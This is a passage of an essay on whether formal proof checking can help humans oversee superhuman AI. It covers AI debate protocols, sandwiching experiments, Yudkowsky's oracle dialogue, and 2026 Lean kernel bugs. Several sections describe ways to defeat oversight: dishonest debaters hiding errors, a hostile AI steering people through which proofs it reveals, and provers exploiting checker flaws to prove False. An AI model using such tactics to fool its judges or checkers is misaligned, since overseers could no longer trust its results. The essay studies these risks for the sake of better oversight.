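*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano (2020), describes people debating physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew contained an error, although neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. Fast tests can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to tell which, he would have to find a factor, and that is far harder than showing that one exists. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. In the physics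 debates, they saw no such way to tell the dishonest arguments from honest ones.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Alice can keep splitting statements in a similar way, so that a true statement always gives two true ones and a false statement gives one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. Alice may not know which, because that depends on whether claims such as A are true.

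A kernel would catch a bad step because it checks every one, but a judge with time for only a few steps is much more likely to miss it. The table shows the chance that a random sample of steps from a 1,000-step argument contains at least one bad step.

| Steps checked | If 1 step is bad | If 100 steps are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 65% |
| 30 | 3% | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 950 | 95% | 100% |

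Spot checks work well when a false conclusion requires many errors, but a single error can ruin a proof. A judge who thinks an argument is 50% likely to be sound, and then finds no fault in ten random steps, should raise that probability only to 50.3%. Bob's protests don't help either, since a dishonest Bob could also claim that a correct argument has a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could have written out and checked in full. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems that debate can decide shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is NP with a verifier that may also use random choices. They considered this a serious practical limit, because experts are often justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write an argument a layperson could follow.

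### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to do as much as possible within that limit. In its simplest version, Alice writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge directly. Bob reads all of it and points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't stop at a claim that nobody knows how to settle. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out its possible factors, for example, she would have to list more numbers than any computer could write down.

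The name refers to efficiency for both the honest debater and the human judge. The honest debater needs only a little more effort than it takes to work through the argument once, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. But the argument must be of manageable length, and a person must be able to check it in full, given enough time. The debaters must also be able to predict accurately how people would judge each step.

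People don't always agree on a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for uncertain judgments. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out those with clear flaws. Alice estimates that three quarters of raters would call one study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her estimate.

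This version works well only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to the individual judgments. If changing the probability of each judgment by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most Kε, the number of human judgments needed grows in proportion to K². For an argument with 1,000 uncertain steps that must all be right, K can be about 1,000, which requires a million times as many judgments as a K of 1. Mathematics avoids these extra judgments when the steps are so exact that every competent judge agrees about them, because the simpler version then applies.

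Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked their theorem about uncertain judgments in Lean, mainly to learn the language. Lean's kernel can confirm that the guarantee follows from the assumptions, but only experiments can show whether real debaters and judges satisfy those assumptions.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

Having to write everything out removes one of debate's main attractions, that the debaters could skip most of a long argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to recover it by changing Bob's role. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice chooses one and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to settle.

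Consider a simplified version with one round and 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. Neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice picks a step and bets that Bob's estimate is too low. If the step is true, Alice gains the difference between 1 and 0.999, and if it is false, Alice loses 0.999. Alice's average gain is

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

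Alice does no better by betting that the estimate is too high. Under the original rules, Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw in Alice's argument. Under the new rules, Alice can't gain unless she finds a flaw in Bob's estimates, so hiding an error from both sides no longer helps her.

The same rules give an honest Alice only a small reward. If all 1,000 steps are true and Bob still gives each a 99.9% probability of being true, Alice gains just 0.001 per debate, so training would need a great many debates to learn from these wins. The method therefore works well only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof whose 1,000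 steps are all essential, ρ is 1,000.

If an argument is unstable, Bob can still defeat it when it is false, but Alice may be unable to win with it when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They also assume that Alice can break a true claim into a stable set of smaller claims and answer every one correctly. Even then, the guarantee covers Alice's accuracy across many questions, so the judge may be wrong about a particular one.

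The proof shows that if Alice makes few claims per round, Bob has a good strategy that needs only moderately more computing power than hers. But the procedure that constructs this strategy needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find a good strategy in some other way. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the current co-authors found and fixed the error, which a kernel would have caught by rejecting the faulty proof.

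Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend precisely on each step. They suggest that future debaters might have to supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This complicates using mathematics to test prover-estimator debate, because the method could do badly on proofs and still work well on medical evidence. A fairer test would use mathematical questions whose answers debaters can support with several independent lines of evidence, such as different ways of estimating the same number.

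### Answers that no person knows

The theory shows that honest debaters can win under certain assumptions. Experiments must determine whether trained models learn to be honest or to write obfuscated arguments instead, and those experiments need ground truth.

School mathematics problems come with answer keys, but they have drawbacks as tests of superhuman oversight. Models may have seen the answers in training. Competent people can also solve the problems, so experimenters have to create an artificial gap between judge and model by choosing a weak judge or withholding information. A method that helps a weak judge supervise a model at school level might fail when the model knows more than anyone.

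Cotra raised this problem in 2021, asking what researchers could compare a model with once it was better than all people at a task. For picking stocks, one answer was to wait a year and see which ones rose. Cotra also expected that methods that had worked for judges at many levels of ability would probably keep working a little beyond the best human level, but sandwiching can't test that extrapolation.

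Formal mathematics could be used to test oversight methods on problems beyond the best human experts. If an AI system proves a new theorem in Lean, the kernel's acceptance provides ground truth even if no person could have found the proof or can follow it. Experimenters could keep the proof secret, have two models debate in ordinary language whether the statement is true, and ask leading mathematicians to judge. In this version of a sandwiching experiment, the kernel would replace the experts, and the best human experts could become the less able group. OpenAI's ten machine-proved results from August 2026 show that suitable material exists, but estimating the false acceptance rate reliably would require hundreds of questions.

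Such a test would still cover only statements that some system had proved or disproved, which may be easier to oversee than those that no system can settle. It would also need false statements that sound as plausible as the true ones, or judges could do well by guessing. The kernel's result applies only to the formal statement, not to the debaters' arguments in ordinary language. A judge who accepted a true theorem because of a faulty argument would be scored as correct, so experimenters would also need to plant errors in arguments for true theorems and count how many the judge caught.

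## The view that mathematics is an exception

Supporters of the first two views expect formal mathematics to help people oversee AI in other fields, as a model to copy or a place to test other methods. Sceptics expect little to carry over. Some of their arguments are recent and concern AI directly, while others come from a dispute about computer programs that began in 1979.

### A safe machine with one bit of output

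Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, explored the limits of proof checking in a dialogue. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob doubts it would be safe. Alice keeps adding restrictions, until the AI sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, runs inside three layers of simulation, learns nothing about people and gives answers of only a few bits. Bob still objects that if the AI's goals are wrong, even its choice between two policies could steer people toward a future that suits a hostile AI.

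Alice finally proposes what Yudkowsky calls a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after a standard set of axioms for mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI sends a proof of it to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this might work. If the verifier is sound, a hostile AI can withhold a proof, but it can't make the verifier output 1 for a statement that has no proof.

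Bob then objects that the system is useless. He wants AI to do something that would lastingly protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs, and adding to general knowledge doesn't count. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says that in his field, the theory of safe AI, most of the work is thinking up theorems. He estimates that if researchers had always had the oracle, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead and his field perhaps a month. Alice then suggests letting the AI propose the theorems, but Bob thinks this would bring the danger back. An AI that outlined a framework for building other AIs could hide a trap in it, and a valid proof about the framework wouldn't reveal the trap.

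Alice's example is no longer hypothetical. Understanding AI (2026) reported, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that on November 20 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This greatly strengthens Alice's claim that such a system could advance mathematics. It doesn't answer Bob, who never denied that an AI could find the proof. A person chose the question, and most mathematicians already expected the answer. Someone who was 95% sure of the hypothesis would gain only about 0.07 bits from the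 oracle's answer of 1. Mathematicians can learn much more by studying the proof itself, which Alice's oracle would have hidden. But reading it gives up some of the oracle's safety, because a hostile AI could use the proof's text to influence the reader.

A later reply to Yudkowsky tries to make the oracle more useful without giving the AI any choice over what it outputs. The verifier can handle any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly, and interactive proofs extend this to the much larger class PSPACE. People can then extract a whole design through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose that designs are strings of three bits and that exactly three of them, 010, 011 and 110, meet the specification. People ask for the first one in numerical order:

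| Question | Verified answer | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| Does any valid design start with 0? | Yes | The first valid design starts with 0 |
| Does any valid design start with 00? | No | It starts with 01 |
| Is 010 valid? | Yes | It is 010 |

The AI proves a "yes" by giving the verifier a valid design. A "no" means that no such design exists, so it generally requires an interactive proof. A design of a million bits would take about a million questions. This method prevents the AI from steering people to 110, even if 110 has a dangerous flaw that the specification doesn't forbid. The first valid design might still have such a flaw by accident.

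The reply lists software, hardware and finding security flaws as clearly feasible uses, though probably not enough to meet Bob's standard. Designing molecular machines might meet it, if anyone could specify them mathematically. The reply concedes that the main obstacle is the lack of mathematical definitions for the problems people want to solve. Bob's complaint therefore still applies in a slightly different form, since people must now think up specifications instead of theorems.

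The AI also remains free to refuse to answer. If it can prove 20 theorems and chooses which proofs to reveal, it can produce more than a million different patterns of answers, which it might use to push its questioners toward a particular plan. The reply calls this a potentially fatal problem and suggests putting the same questions to different AIs, or deciding in advance which question will follow each possible response.

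Bob's standard is much stricter than most users need. A verified compression library won't protect the world from hostile AI, but people who compress files still benefit from it. The dialogue gives a good reason not to expect proof checking to solve all of AI safety, but a much weaker reason to think it has little use outside mathematics.

### Whether people can trust a proof nobody reads

A much older objection is that mathematics did not become trustworthy through formal checking. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes a proof as a message that a mathematician explains to colleagues, writes up and sends to referees. Readers who find it convincing restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other work, and confidence in the theorem grows at each stage. In one of the paper's examples, American and Japanese topologists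 announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider only when a third group produced another proof that supported the Americans.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were arguing against program verification, then a young field. A formal proof about even a small program could fill dozens of tedious pages, so nobody would read it, discuss it or build on it. A programmer who received the message "VERIFIED" would have to accept it on blind faith. They also predicted that the message would never appear for a large program doing real work, because such programs change constantly and have messy specifications. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates.

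Readers answered that November in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of letters. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport did not believe that a "general election" should decide whether a theorem is correct, and compared a program without any argument for its correctness to an unproved conjecture. W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet people trust the compiler. Maurer also explained that a large verification can be divided up by proving each subroutine correct once, then using those results in the proof of the main program. De Millo and colleagues replied that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing.

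There is now good evidence that formal verification works. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, lists a verified operating-system core, a verified compiler and a verified implementation of HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections. It also notes that even formally verified software can have bugs. According to Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the evidence suggests that people don't find those bugs in the verified code. When researchers tested the verified compiler, for example, the bugs they found were in its unverified parts. The prediction that no substantial program would ever be verified was wrong, and so was the claim that a proof must be readable to be worth anything. There is still a social process, but much of it now concerns the proof checker. Many people use the same checker's kernel, look for bugs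 in it and write competing versions, so they don't have to build trust in each new proof from scratch.

The 1979 argument is more persuasive about what a statement means than about whether its proof is valid. Kallel and El Louadi point out that someone who reads a proof line by line also checks whether the theorem makes sense, and that this check is lost when a kernel checks the proof instead. They compare two results from OpenAI's models in 2026. In May, a model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a simplified version that they had checked themselves, and mathematicians in the field accepted the result within weeks. In August, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture in another field came with a Lean proof, and four weeks later mathematicians were still arguing about whether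 it showed what OpenAI said it did. The second case shows that a machine-checked proof can fail to settle a dispute, but two cases about different problems can't establish that human reading made the difference.

### Proofs about programs and proofs about machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer gave a different reason to doubt verification. His paper *Program verification* distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause physical machines to do things. People can prove theorems about an algorithm, but they can learn how a particular computer will behave only from experience, because a chip may fail or overheat. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

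In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and objected that their field had never promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, had done so. Hoare had written that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone. But the mathematician Richard Dudley later pointed out that a version quoted in the debate left out the words "in any given environment". With those words restored, the prediction depends on the environment, including the computer that runs the program.

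In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise offered a way to settle the dispute by treating verification as applied mathematics. Its theorems are about models, as Dickson's later objection stresses, but theorems about planets are also about models and are still useful. Like Omohundro, Barwise thought that people could model the computers they design quite well. He worried more about models of a program's surroundings, since users do things that nobody anticipated.

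*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), a draft by one of the founders of AI research, illustrates the difference with a program that directs planes to land. One specification covers only the program's messages and requires that it not clear a plane to land until it has received a signal that the previous plane has left the runway. A proof can establish this from the program's text. The other specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, obedient pilots and the absence of aircraft the program doesn't know about. McCarthy thought people could also prove that a program meets the second kind of specification, within a mathematical theory of pilots and planes. The conclusion would be only as reliable as the theory.

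Fetzer's argument also applies to mathematics, because Lean's kernel runs on a physical computer. Mathematicians can still rely on the kernel, since they can run several kernels on different machines. The gap between programs and machines therefore doesn't make mathematics an exception. The need for a theory of pilots comes closer to making it one, because a theorem about prime numbers requires nothing like that theory.

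### The regress from formal to informal

Kallel and El Louadi adapt Fetzer's argument to the gap between a formal statement and the question behind it. They call the result the grounding regress:

1. Someone wants a machine to prove that a formal statement, S, faithfully expresses an informal question, Q.
2. A formal proof can relate only formal objects, so someone must first write Q in the formal language. Call this version S′.
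3. The machine may be able to prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but that leaves open whether S′ faithfully expresses Q.
4. Adding a third formal version raises the same question again. The process ends only when a person judges, without a proof, that some formal statement means what the question means.

In one of the letters from 1979, Joshua Turner made nearly the same point about software. He wrote that a verifier could show only that two encodings of a specification did the same thing, never that either was what the customer wanted. Maurer accepted that no one can prove what users want, and expected verified programs to contain mistakes of this kind, such as sending a check for $0.00 because nobody had told the program not to. These mistakes were already common. Another letter writer, Richard Hill, cited a survey of 69 organizations in which routine debugging and emergency fixes took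 only 17% of the time spent maintaining and enhancing programs, while improvements for users took 40%.

The regress does rule out a formal guarantee that a statement is faithful. It doesn't rule out evidence, and machines can help to produce that. Suppose two people independently write definitions of a prime number:

- a positive whole number whose only divisors are 1 and itself
- a positive whole number with exactly two divisors

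A program that tries to prove the definitions equivalent will fail, and a search for exceptions will immediately find the number 1, which meets the first definition but not the second. Someone then has to decide whether 1 should count as prime. Mathematicians have agreed that it should not, so the first definition is wrong. The final decision is still an informal judgment, as the regress implies, but it is much easier than deciding whether a long definition is right in every case.

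If two people each get 10% of definitions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, both will get the same definition wrong only 1% of the time. Even then, comparing their versions would miss the problem only if their mistakes were equivalent. McCarthy recommended redundant specifications in 1989 to catch such mistakes. Two AI models trained on similar text are more likely to share a misunderstanding, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a definition is right. Testing also helps. According to Paulson, the developers of the seL4 operating-system core still test its verified code, partly to confirm that the interface it offers to other programs is what they intended.

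Kallel and El Louadi go too far when they say that the regress must end in "unaided human judgement", because people can use tests and comparisons to aid their judgment. They also don't show that the judge must be human. A language model can read a question in English and a statement in Lean and judge whether they match, without first translating the question into Lean. It may be wrong, but so may a person. The difficulty is deciding how far to trust the model, especially if it might try to deceive its supervisors. This is the original problem of scalable oversight, applied to a statement that is usually much shorter than the proof.

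The regress affects mathematics as much as any other field, but mathematicians have an advantage at the final judgment because they usually agree about simple cases, such as whether 1 is prime. People trying to define a fair decision or a good life may disagree about the test cases as well.

### Fields with no agreed test of success

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, thinks this difference could become dangerous. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) describes philosophy as in a sense "the opposite of math". A proof can settle a mathematical debate, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes, but philosophy may have no fixed number of rounds after which people can safely stop. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that may revise its output many times. The machine solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer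 can't tell whether its current answer is final.

This makes it hard to train AI to do philosophy well. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to earlier arguments. A model might learn to evaluate ideas from examples of people's judgments. But there are few examples of people proposing original ideas, and the changes in how a philosopher thinks are mostly hidden. Dai sees no reason to be confident that a system could do philosophy well without those two parts, by searching for the ideas that a learned evaluator scores highest.

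Companies can use automatic checks to train AI on mathematics and programming, and they have stronger financial reasons to automate science and technology than philosophy. The research organization Forethought, in its summary of an interview with Dai, asks whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must "lag dangerously behind" its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Strategic plans are also hard to check, because a government can't go through the same crisis twice to compare two plans, and a bad plan sometimes succeeds by luck. Dai's larger fear is that a civilization with powerful AI could act on mistaken ideas about what is valuable, and so waste most of what the future could offer.

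The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, giving about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical ability, which seems to have come with general intelligence, and the same might happen with AI. Bentham's Bulldog rates existing models' philosophical answers as better than most undergraduates' but worse than doctoral students'. Compared with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that suggests a large gap between AI's abilities in mathematics and philosophy, though it is one person's impression. Nobody can measure the gap precisely, because philosophy has no answer key.

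The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to close this gap that relies on skills carrying over from fields where people can check the answers. Developers would train several AIs to follow different rules of reasoning. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple general theories. Developers would test all of them on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most accurate ones about philosophy.

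Dai doubts that methods which work for science will work equally well for philosophy, because people understand scientific progress much better than philosophical progress, and the two look quite different. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan could fail if moral knowledge depends on starting with the right intuitions. Suppose two AIs each answer 95% of the test questions correctly, but one concludes that insect suffering matters a great deal and the other that it doesn't matter at all. Their test scores give no reason to prefer either conclusion.

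Agreement between AIs would be some evidence that they were right, as it is when independent definitions of a prime number agree. A commenter on Dai's post suggested improving models of philosophical reasoning until they kept agreeing with each other and with careful human reasoning. Dai replied that all the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test.

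## Can a proof checker withstand a prover stronger than its makers?

Supporters and sceptics have so far assumed that any proof a kernel accepts is valid. But a clever enough prover could find a flaw in the kernel and write a "proof" that exploits it. This was mostly a theoretical worry until the summer of 2026, when people using AI found several such flaws in Lean. That November, mathematicians accepted an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis mainly because Lean's checkers had accepted it, though nobody could have read it in full.

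### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis in a day

Alpöge's release on November 20 consisted of a four-page announcement and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the argument. The archive has 17 million lines, which would take a referee 197 days to read at one line per second without a break. Volunteers instead ran software checks and judged the results by four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier.

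Buzzard wrote the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard expected some people to say that the papers with Lean code must be correct, and others to say that Lean's recent bugs made the code nearly worthless as evidence. Buzzard's own view is that the code is important evidence, but only after someone has answered these questions:

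1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

The first question was unusually easy because Alpöge proved a statement already in Mathlib, `RiemannHypothesis`, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. For most research-level theorems, the volunteers would have had to vet a new statement. The zeta function, `riemannZeta` in Mathlib, turns one complex number into another. The hypothesis is that if this function equals zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The usual statement also excludes the negative even numbers, where the zeros have long been understood. Mathlib's statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

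Lean's front end compiles the code by running all the tactics, building the proof terms and passing them to the kernel. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. He recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. The files matched, which ruled out a doctored library in which `riemannZeta` meant something else.

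The third question is necessary because a theorem's name may not match what the theorem states. A dishonest author could redefine `RiemannHypothesis` as the statement that 1 = 1 and then prove that. Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, guards against this by comparing the submission with a challenge file, where the user has written the correct statement and left a placeholder for the proof. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user also lists the theorems to check and the axioms the proof may use.

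The challenge file for the Riemann proof contained five statements and relied only on Mathlib. One was the hypothesis itself, and another was the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes close relatives of the zeta function. A second tool, con-leche, has a comparison mode written separately from Comparator. It matched all five theorems after checking the 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms) in the challenge. Sutherland also confirmed that the proofs used only the three standard axioms.

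To answer the last question, the volunteers had to separate the proof from any code that came with it. Lean source files can run programs while they compile, and those programs can write to disk or even change what the word `theorem` does. The volunteers therefore exported the finished proof as a list of declarations and terms, which is data and can't run anything. The exported file was 61.6 gigabytes. The table shows what Sutherland had recorded by 22:05 UTC.

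| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust | Full export | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, newest version | Full export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Lean4lean | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
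| Official kernel | Full export | Still running |
| Con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | Full export | Declined, because they did not support one type in the proof |

A checker that declines a proof has neither found an error in it nor confirmed anything. By 13:55 UTC the next day, about 21 hours after Sutherland's compilation finished, the official kernel and con-ron had also accepted the export, and dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same file. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities then certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

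Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had raised many of the same problems two months earlier. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents worked largely on their own from August 7 to August 17. They followed the known argument of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor and divided it into 29,511 theorems. People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements, some of which were false. They caught several of the false ones by checking one another's work. Nobody outside the team had to read the intermediate statements, since a sound kernel would not accept a proof of a false one.

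Outsiders needed a powerful enough computer to run the check. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines, and his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until it compiled, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. However, someone who checks a proof on hardware supplied by its author is not fully independent. Exporting the proof reduces the memory needed to check it. Con-leche checked the Riemann proof with only about 50 gigabytes, although someone still had to compile the code first to produce the export.

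The two cases also differ in how much depended on the checker. Mathematicians had accepted Wiles's argument for three decades, so a flaw in Lean would hardly have changed anyone's mind about Fermat's Last Theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers' results were nearly all the evidence that the proof was valid.

Outside such famous cases, the kernel may be the part of the procedure that fails least often. *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files meant to support claims on Artificial Wasteland's own website. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The sample is small, and nobody wrote the files to exploit a kernel.

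### A false disproof that two kernels accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with help from AI. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, the main independent kernel.

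The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the official kernel omitted a check on one part of certain complicated type definitions. Nanoda made that check, but the copy used was a week old and lacked an unrelated check that its developers had since added. Kumar's file exploited both gaps. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proofs. This is the worst possible failure for a kernel, because anyone who can prove `False` can prove any other statement in one more line, including the Riemann hypothesis or its negation.

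Lean's developers released a fix for review within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped them search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, which found more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of these. The developers fixed them, added tests based on the Collatz exploit to the Lean Kernel Arena, and made an online version of Comparator run nanoda by default.

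All these bugs required someone to send unusual definitions directly to the kernel, because Lean's front end would have rejected them. Some people therefore suggested restricting the features that allow this. De Moura called the idea misguided. A determined attacker can get around the front end in other ways, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

Other flaws were outside the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, reported a fault in Lean's text-handling code, found with GPT-5.6, that made Lean display a tiny, meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so successful compilation alone would not have ruled out a trick of this kind. The checks on the export were much stronger evidence, because nanoda is written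 in a different language and Sutherland's con-leche was built with a later version of Lean.

The software accepted the false disproof, but according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a public bet between two specialists, everyone who reviewed Kumar's file could tell that it was cheating, and so could Claude. Kumar had used the bug as a joke to help launch a company whose product relies on a rival proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. A real attacker would have had far more places to hide the cheating in a file of 17 million lines.

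### Kernels with their own correctness proofs

Testing can find bugs in a kernel but can't show that none remain. Lean's developers therefore wanted a verified kernel, one with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Carneiro's lean4lean project had been working toward this for years and had already exposed one soundness bug. But Carneiro had built lean4lean by closely following the official kernel, so it also contained the Collatz bug. Its proof of correctness did not yet cover the kind of definition involved. De Moura thought finishing that part of the proof would have revealed the bug.

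Joachim Breitner, who works for the nonprofit that develops Lean, looked for a faster route. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a first attempt, begun on July 30, at a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. Its successor, Con-leche, has a single proof that covers its whole algorithm, so it doesn't have to justify each step while it runs.

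That proof interprets everything con-leche accepts in terms of sets. Each type corresponds to a set, and each term of the type corresponds to a member of that set. `False` is a type with no members, so it corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would have to correspond to a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

Lean began to include con-leche and three other additional kernels in October. De Moura's announcement, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), also sets out what the guarantee assumes:

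- **Set theory is consistent.** If the set theory in the proof contained a contradiction, it could prove anything, including that a faulty kernel was sound. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so a further proof in the same theory would not remove this assumption.
- **The official kernel checked con-leche's proof correctly.** This is somewhat circular, since doubts about the official kernel were a reason to build con-leche.
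- **The compiler and runtime work.** The proof is about con-leche's source code, but what checks a theorem is machine code running on a real computer.

Few mathematicians will worry about the first assumption, because most of mathematics already rests on set theory. The second deserves more attention, because Claude wrote both con-leche and its correctness proof, under Breitner's heavy supervision. Claude also found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the same family of models supplied both the proof and one of the checkers. A supervisor who suspected Claude of cheating should give more weight to nanoda and the official kernel, which people developed before Claude could do such work. Both accepted the Riemann proof. People can also use those kernels to recheck con-leche's correctness proof, so they don't have to trust Claude's account of it.

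Con-ron addresses the third assumption. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug that made con-leche accept a bad proof is very unlikely to exist in the Rust compiler too. Neither kernel's proof rules out errors caused by the processor.

Verification did not make the kernel slower. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Library size is a more serious problem than speed. One AI-written project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. At the Riemann proof's rate of about 3.6 gigabytes per million lines, the export of a billion-line library would be 3.6 terabytes. De Moura says the current approach to external checking won't scale that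 far. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), two of the three critics from 1979, regard all this as the regress they warned about. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they argue that formal proof hides the need for trust behind layers of software. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compromised compiler can insert code that isn't in a program's source, so inspecting the source is not enough. They also warn that one undetected false lemma in a shared library could let people prove anything, and so corrupt every later result.

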